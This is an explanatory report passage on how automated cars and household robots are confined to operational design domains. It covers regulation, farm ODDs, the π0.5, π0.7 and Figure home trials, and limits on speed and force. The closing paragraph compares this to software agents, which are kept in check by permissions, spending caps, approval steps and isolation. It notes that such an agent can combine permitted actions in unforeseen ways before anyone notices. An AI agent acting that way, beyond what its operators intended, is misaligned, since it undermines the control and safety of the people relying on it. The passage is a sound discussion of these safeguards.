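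American buyers paid for the hardware and then $2,500 a year to use it. A commuter who spends 20 minutes of each of 230 working days in slow traffic on an approved highway spends about 77 hours a year there. If half of those hours are dark or wet, or have no suitable car in front, the annual fee works out to about $65 for each of the 38 usable hours, excluding the hardware. A system that worked at normal motorway speeds might be usable for an hour a day, which would lower the fee to about $22 an hour if the same share of time were lost.

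The interruptions also make the system less useful during the hours when it does work. A driver who starts a film in a jam has to stop watching when traffic speeds up. S&P Global reports that early Level 3 systems, priced at €6,000 to €7,000, disappointed customers partly because they switched off so regularly.

Other carmakers reached similar conclusions. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series, and its head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was not yet high enough for Level 3 to be profitable. Stellantis shelved its version in 2025, citing cost, limited interest and the complexity of validation. Validation is complex even though a narrow domain is supposed to make it easier, because the manufacturer must still show that the car can cope alone for ten seconds with whatever happens. The manufacturer also has few paying customers over whom to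 spread the cost of that work.

WardsAuto reports that Mercedes has replaced Drive Pilot in the S-Class with what it calls a "Level 2++" system. The change makes commercial sense because such a system helps in many more places, but it is doubtful for safety because it brings back the problem Tesla and Ford had with drivers who stop paying attention. Mercedes is also developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph) and testing a driverless S-Class in Abu Dhabi.

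### Newer rules let the maker declare the domain

The UN's vehicle forum adopted a much broader regulation in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Regulation 185 covers automated driving systems in cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months, about 30 January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

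Khastgir, who wrote the British ODD specification, calls the new regulation "use-case agnostic" in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). It is not confined to motorways or to one top speed. A companion text, Global Technical Regulation 26, has similar content for countries with other approval systems, including the United States. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft companion text, explains that a manufacturer must describe its own ODD, including the area, roads, speed limits, weather, light and other traffic. Under the draft, the manufacturer submits a safety case, undergoes audits and reports on how the vehicles perform in service, rather than meeting numerical performance requirements.

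According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), officials drafting the rules said openly that they rely more on these methods than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". A draft clause it describes would let a company enter a new area without changing its ODD if the company had considered the conditions there. The company would have to amend the safety case if the traffic laws or local driving behaviour differed from those it had already shown it could handle.

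Countries are still discussing how to monitor an ODD and what should happen when a vehicle leaves it. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), lists unresolved questions about recording data and deactivating a feature after an ODD exit. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety group have proposed two rules that Regulation 157 already contains: the car should suspend films and games when it starts to hand back control, and it should stop safely if the driver is not ready in time.

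Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also starts from the manufacturer's proposal. The government authorises a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally, and the authorisation specifies the locations and circumstances in which each feature may drive it. The Act's safety principles must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a benchmark much like the one in Regulation 157. A company is legally responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat is immune from most driving offences while the feature is on. That person must respond to a takeover request in time, but the Act itself does not set the number of seconds. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

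China has kept more of the detail in binding rules. Its mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, published in July 2026, applies to new models from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If a Level 3 driver fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes as part of its minimum risk manoeuvre.

### A fixed domain compared with a declared one

A boundary set by a regulator is easy to enforce because an inspector can check whether a system switches on at 140 km/h, or on a road with cycle lanes, without judging the manufacturer's whole safety argument. Tesla could not have satisfied such a rule by saying that the driver chooses the conditions.

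The drawback is that the regulator has to set limits for systems that do not exist yet. Carmakers waited almost two years for the maximum speed to rise from 60 to 130 km/h, however good their sensors were. A robotaxi that drives well in cities could never qualify under Regulation 157, because the streets there have pedestrians.

A declared domain can fit each system, as under California's permits, but its safety depends on how well the authority audits the claim. Drive Pilot's sales suggest that customers will pay little for a narrow domain, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason to declare as wide a domain as the authority will accept. The authority also has to judge evidence that the manufacturer chose and largely produced.

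Regulation 157 combines the two methods sensibly. It fixes road type and speed, which a car can check reliably, and leaves weather limits to the manufacturer and the auditor, because the right limits depend on the sensors. Regulation 185 could do something similar for particular uses, such as setting a maximum speed for driverless shuttles or a minimum takeover time for every Level 3 car. Each fixed limit would exclude some systems that could operate safely outside it, but it would still apply when an audit was poor.

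## Household robots and other general-purpose agents

Homes vary far more than motorways, which are similar enough for a regulator to describe in a sentence. A household robot also has to do many different jobs. Many robots outside the home avoid both difficulties because people arrange the surroundings to suit the machine.

A welding arm in a car factory repeats the same movements behind a fence, on parts that always arrive in the same position. Opening the gate stops the arm. The fence limits novelty more reliably than a domain monitor could, because it keeps out people and objects that the arm cannot recognise. Warehouse operators similarly keep ordinary foot traffic out of the area where fleets of mobile robots carry shelves across a flat, mapped floor. When a worker has to fetch a fallen box, the operator can stop the robots nearby.

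### What a domain needs on a farm

A farmer can prepare a field for a machine but cannot control the weather or keep every walker out. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to write ODDs for such places. Two of the four researchers work for CLAAS, a maker of harvesters.

One version of the operational design domain for farm machines keeps the groups that road engineers use (scenery, environment and moving objects) and adds one called "process", because a farm machine changes its surroundings as it works. Each process entry has a starting state, a trigger and an end state. For example, a passing cutter bar reduces the crop's height from 70 cm to 20 cm. A machine can therefore take itself outside its domain, for instance by raising so much dust that its sensors' range becomes too short.

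Engineers look for gaps in a draft ODD by comparing it with imagined scenes, and they revise it until no new scene requires a change. In one example, the draft allows a driverless tractor to till any field in Europe, day or night, unless it is raining or snowing.

| Scene or problem | Change to the draft |
|---|---|
| A field in the foothills of the Austrian Alps | Slopes of no more than 10% |
| A walker on a snow-covered field | No snow or frozen ground |
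| Dense fog in Denmark | Visibility of at least 50 metres |
| Too many conditions across Europe to collect data on | Fields in Germany only |
| A very tall person half hidden by crop residue | No people 2 metres tall or more |

The last change shows the limits of the method. Felske and colleagues exclude tall people because their hypothetical software might mistake one for a tree. But if it does, a monitor that relies on the same software will not detect that the system has left its domain. The exclusion works only if something else, such as a fence, keeps tall people out.

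Their second example, a wheat harvest, depends more on preparing the site. Trained staff first cut the strip around the edge so that the harvester has a clear boundary to detect. Other machines must stay a minimum distance away, so the software doesn't have to predict their paths. The draft domain allows people in the field only if they are inside a machine. But after imagining a dog walker and spectators with umbrellas, the researchers add people on foot to the domain, because nobody can reliably keep them out.

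Both examples are deliberately simple, and a specification for a real harvester would be much longer. Other industries have their own lists, such as a mining specification for collision-avoidance systems that covers dust, light and terrain. NATO has a model that estimates how likely a vehicle is to cross a given piece of ground.

### Why a home is harder to specify

Household robots have no widely shared list of operating conditions. The ISO categories for roads do not cover a cluttered worktop, a bunk bed or a sleeping cat. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the announcement of a household robot model, every home has different objects in different places.

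A home also changes from day to day as residents move chairs, leave bags on the stairs and invite friends with toddlers. A robotaxi company can update one map for its whole fleet, but each household robot needs its own map, and only the residents know in advance about some changes, such as a visit from their grandchildren.

The user also chooses the task. A robotaxi's job is always to drive somewhere, while a household robot might have to fold towels in the morning and clear a bedside table with medicine on it in the afternoon. The farm researchers' "process" category would help here, because a task can change the conditions the robot works in. If the robot mops the kitchen, for instance, it wets the floor, and its wheels may then slip.

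Neither a restrictive nor a permissive ODD handles unlisted conditions well in a home. A restrictive ODD would require the robot to stop whenever it met something its makers had not listed as allowed, such as a birthday balloon. A permissive one would let the robot keep working beside a lit candle if its makers had not specifically ruled that out.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose engineers describe a kitchen with yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the floor is wet, whether the hob is on and whether a child is present. Each new attribute doubles the number of possible kitchens. With 10 attributes there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which a team could test one by one. With 30 there are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, and testing them all at ten seconds each would take about 340 years.

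An ODD reduces the number of combinations of conditions by fixing some of the attributes. Fixing 20 of 30 two-valued attributes would leave only 1,024 combinations. A factory can do that with a fence and a flat floor, but few people would buy a robot that required them to keep 20 features of their kitchen constant.

A robot that learns from examples doesn't need to see every combination, because most attributes don't affect most actions. To open a drawer, for example, it needs to account for the shape of the handle but not the colour of the wall. Suppose that no action depends on more than three of the 30 attributes, and that each attribute is equally likely to be present or absent, independently of the others. There are 4,060 ways to choose three attributes and 8 combinations of present and absent for each choice, which makes 32,480 cases to learn. The chance that 104 random homes all lack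 a particular case is (7/8)¹⁰⁴, or about one in a million, so the homes have about a 97% chance of containing every case.

Real attributes are less evenly distributed. If one home in 100 has an oxygen cylinder for a patient and one in 100 has candles burning, and the two are independent, only one home in 10,000 has both. The chance that any of 104 homes has both is about 1%.

Combinatorial testing, the usual way to test combinations, picks a small set of cases that covers many of them. Wiesbrock argues that it gives no valid measure of a learned system's quality because it ignores how often each case occurs, and that test cases should instead appear in proportion to their real frequency. This is the right way to estimate an average success rate, but such a test would almost never include the candles and the oxygen together. Makers have to look for dangerous combinations deliberately, as the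 farm researchers do with their scenes.

### Testing π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

The robotics company Physical Intelligence built π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements for a wheeled robot with two arms. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model could do chores in homes that were not in its training data.

The training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes. This data made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other robots, including arms fixed in place, and from images and text on the web.

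The most realistic test took place in the kitchens and bedrooms of three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put items in a drawer, dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket, and many of the tasks took two to five minutes. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, averaged over ten trials, so putting away half the dishes earned about 50%. Black and colleagues report that the robots succeeded consistently in all three homes.

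A second experiment measured how the number of training locations affected performance. The researchers trained separate versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, then tested each in mock homes that were not in any version's training data. The training sets all had the same number of distinct examples, so any difference came from the variety of locations rather than the amount of data. Average performance on four chores generally rose with the number of locations.

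The version trained on 104 other locations did about as well as a control model trained on data from the test homes. For these chores, data from the particular home added little once the model had trained on about a hundred others. This is strong evidence that a robot need not learn each home separately, though it concerns average performance on four chores.

Performance was much worse without the data from other robots and the other additional sources, even for a model trained on the test homes.

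The robot had more trouble with new objects than with new rooms. Training in more locations helped it pick up requested items of both familiar and unfamiliar types, but it improved more slowly with the unfamiliar ones. Images and text from the web made a large difference for unfamiliar types, probably because they show many objects that the robots had never handled.

Most of the reported failures look harmless. The robot struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles, lost sight of a spill behind its own arm, and sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. But the model sends target positions to the motors 50 times a second, and the control system has no separate collision detection, so a robot that keeps closing a drawer could injure a child who puts a hand in it.

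### The 2026 successors

Physical Intelligence released a successor, π0.7, in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (*π0.7*, 2026) trained it on failed and clumsy attempts as well as good ones, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. When the robot is working, its instructions also specify the highest quality and no mistakes.

They tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions for tasks such as tidying objects and cleaning up spills. It did much better than π0.5 and the intermediate version, π0.6.

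Another test measured whether the robot would follow an instruction that contradicted its training data, in which robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a separate tub. The researchers asked for the reverse. Models trained on such data often ignore the instruction and repeat what they have seen, but π0.7 was much more likely to comply. This helps if a resident tells the robot to leave the pills where they are. It also makes the robot more likely to put dishes in the rubbish if asked, so safety depends more on what users request.

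People can also extend what π0.7 can do by talking to it. The researchers coached it step by step through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. They could then use records of the coaching to train a higher-level model that generates the instructions, so that the robot can do the task without a coach. The robot can thus start using a new appliance without anyone revising a specification.

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they generally cannot measure how novel a test instruction is, because their model's training data are so broad. An ODD for such a model is hard to write because even its makers don't know exactly where familiar conditions end.

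Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, published the results of a larger test on 17 September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had robots running its Helix 2.5 model tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that the robot passed only if it finished the whole task, which for the living room meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys. A single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. Figure collected no data in the homes beforehand, used one fixed version of the model for each task, and checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the data for those tasks.

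The result looks much worse than it would under the scoring used for π0.5. If a robot has a 96% chance of putting away each of 14 toys, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 56% chance (0.96¹⁴) of clearing the whole room. The same robot would average 96% if it were scored by the share of steps completed.

For comparison, Figure tested a model with the same design and the same data for the three tasks, but without pretraining on Index, the company's large collection of recorded human behaviour. That model succeeded in 9% of trials. The previous version, Helix 02, had needed data from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 succeeded as often in 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had at a single site, with half as much task data.

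极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that some of Figure's peers deny that the model generalises at all. Part of the dispute may be about what "generalise" means. The homes and objects in the test were new, but 腾讯科技 points out that the model had already trained on all three chores in other places. The test therefore gives good evidence about how the model performs in new homes, but no evidence about how it handles new tasks.

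The success rate is also a poor measure of safety, because it counts a toy left under the sofa and a dangerous movement that a person had to stop as the same kind of failure. Even if none of the 420 trials had been dangerous, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.7% of such tasks are dangerous. At five chores a day, there could still be about 13 dangerous ones a year in each home.

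### 1X's NEO and the safety standards

A company can sell a household robot before its software can do every chore if people help with the rest. 1X opened orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025 at $20,000. The company planned for NEO to do simple chores on its own. For a chore NEO did not know, the owner could book a session in which a 1X employee guided it remotely.

An employee who steers the robot's movements does more than Waymo's remote assistants, who only advise a car. The employee can handle tasks that the software has never learned, but if many owners want help on the same evening, the result is the same staffing problem as in the San Francisco power cut. Remote control also lets a stranger see into the home. 1X therefore required the owner's approval for each session and let owners geofence parts of the house by marking them as off limits.

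Other limits apply in every room. NEO weighs about 30 kg, and its motors move its joints by pulling on tendons, a design 1X chose to make contact with people gentler. 1X also ruled out handling hot, heavy or sharp things. The robot's weight doesn't depend on its software, but the rule against sharp things works only if the robot can recognise a knife, even when a tea towel covers it.

The main international safety standard for such machines, ISO 13482, dates from 2014. It covers three groups of robots that help people in daily life: mobile servant robots, devices that assist a person's movements, and machines that carry people. A household humanoid fits best in the first group. ISO has since worked on a revision that extends the standard to service robots more generally.

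The usual emergency response for a machine is to cut the power, but a two-legged robot that loses power while standing falls over. Older safety rules did not anticipate this problem. The robot's minimal risk condition has to be something like sitting or kneeling, which takes time and working motors to reach. In 2025, an ISO group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. It would not directly cover household robots.

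### Widening the domain one job at a time

Robot.com, formerly Kiwibot, began with delivery robots on university campuses and is now moving into other workplaces. Its R-noid robot has arms and a humanoid upper body on wheels. It packs orders and loads boxes, and uses Physical Intelligence's AI (Popa, 2026, *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids*).

According to 智东西's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026), R-noid starts with five roles: restaurant helper, packer, picker, organiser and receptionist. The company does not present it as an all-purpose assistant for factories and homes. By June 2026 it had placed nearly 40 of the robots with about a dozen customers. One robot loads food into delivery robots at a golf course in New York. Felipe Chavez, the chief executive, expects the number of tasks to grow.

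This resembles Waymo's gradual expansion, except that Robot.com adds jobs as well as places. Staff can likewise study the failures in one job before the robot takes on the next. A restaurant or warehouse can also adapt its layout and train its employees, which makes it more like a factory than a home.

The objection is that location-by-location approval may never be used in homes, because a robotaxi company that opens a new city gains thousands of customers who share the same streets, while a household robot maker gains one family with each new home. The π0.5 results also suggest that checking each home would add little for ordinary tidying, since a model trained on data from 104 other locations did as well as one trained on data from the test homes. Expanding by task makes more sense. A maker could let its robots handle towels in every home from the start, and knives or medicine only after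 separate tests.

### Training for every home

Figure takes nearly the opposite approach. Its *Project Go-Big* argues that household robots can match human intelligence only by learning from a vast amount of real-world experience. The company is collecting data with Brookfield, a property company that owns more than 100,000 homes, and says its robots learned to move through cluttered spaces solely from video of people. eWeek's *Figure's Humanoid Robot Picks Up Toys, Wipes Surfaces in New Demo* quotes Figure as saying that Helix 02 keeps learning new tasks "just by adding new data".

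If this works, a maker would not need to list the attributes of a home, because the training data would cover the ordinary variety of homes and the model would handle the rest. The jump from 9% to 56% and the rise in π0.5's performance with the number of training locations are both good evidence that broad data help.

However, a household would need a success rate far above 56%. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a substantial gap between such demonstrations and dependable housework. A robot with a 56% chance of finishing each of three daily chores would finish all three on about 18% of days, assuming the results are independent. The rate may rise quickly, since the generation before Helix 2.5 still needed data from each site.

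Companies that train general models still adapt them. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a service that lets customers fine-tune a model on their own data and run it on their robots. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) presents general models as a way to reduce, but not eliminate, the data and effort that each new task, environment or robot needs. Tesla similarly kept its robotaxis inside a geofence while promoting a general driving system.

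Robots would still need limits even if their average performance improved. As a robot becomes more reliable, its owner watches it less and gives it more to do, so the rare failures happen with nobody in the room. Tesla and Ford had the same problem with drivers who stopped supervising.

### Limiting actions instead of places

A maker can also restrict what the robot does rather than where it works. ISO guidance already takes this approach with factory arms that work beside people without a fence, limiting how hard an arm may press on or strike each part of a person's body. 1X's rule against hot, heavy and sharp things applies the same principle in the home.

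The main advantage is that some of these limits don't depend on recognising anything. The energy of a moving arm is:

E = ½mv²

A moving arm's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its effective mass and v its speed. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kg has 2 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre a second and 0.5 joules at half that speed. The motor controllers can enforce a speed limit in any home, whether the arm is about to touch a cushion or a face. With a model like π0.5, which only sends target positions, engineers could put the limit in the layer between the model and the motors, where a mistake by the model could not override it.

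Different kinds of action limit vary in how much they ask of the robot's perception.

| Limit | What the robot must detect | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed | Its own joint movements | It moves slowly into something fragile |
| Maximum force | The load on its motors | It gently hands a child a bottle of bleach |
| Forbidden rooms | Its position | A resident carries the hazard into another room |
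| Forbidden objects | What each object is | It fails to recognise a knife |
| Permission before certain tasks | What the task involves | The owner approves without checking |

The limits near the top of the table are easy to enforce but prevent only some kinds of harm. A robot that moves slowly and gently can still put a towel on a hot hob. To avoid that, it has to recognise the hob and detect that it is on. Domain monitors have the same problem detecting fog and construction zones.

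Action limits can also make the robot less useful. At half speed, a chore that is mostly moving things takes nearly twice as long, and a robot that cannot touch anything hot or sharp cannot cook most meals. Limiting the speed of the arms also doesn't limit the energy of a fall. A 30 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres releases about 200 joules, roughly a hundred times the energy of the arm at 1 metre a second. A wheeled base with a low centre of mass reduces that danger, but a robot with such a base cannot climb stairs.

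Limits on speed and force are the best starting point for a home robot, because they hold even when the software misinterprets its sensor data. The training results then justify letting the robot work in homes it has not visited, starting with low-risk tasks and adding riskier ones after separate tests. A few limits on where the robot can go are still worth keeping, such as a physical gate at the top of the stairs, which works even when the robot's estimate of its position is wrong.

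Software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer for a user, offer a partial comparison. An agent has no weather or road type to specify, so its operators mostly limit its actions. They can let it read files but not delete them, cap what it spends, or require a person's approval before it sends a message. They can also run it in an environment isolated from the systems it might damage, much as a fence isolates a factory arm. If the permissions are set correctly, a computer can block a forbidden command without judging its context, whereas a robot can physically push any door within reach. But an agent can combine permitted actions in ways nobody foresaw, and it may complete many of them before a person notices. Stopping it may not leave the system in a safe state, for example if it has already moved half the files.
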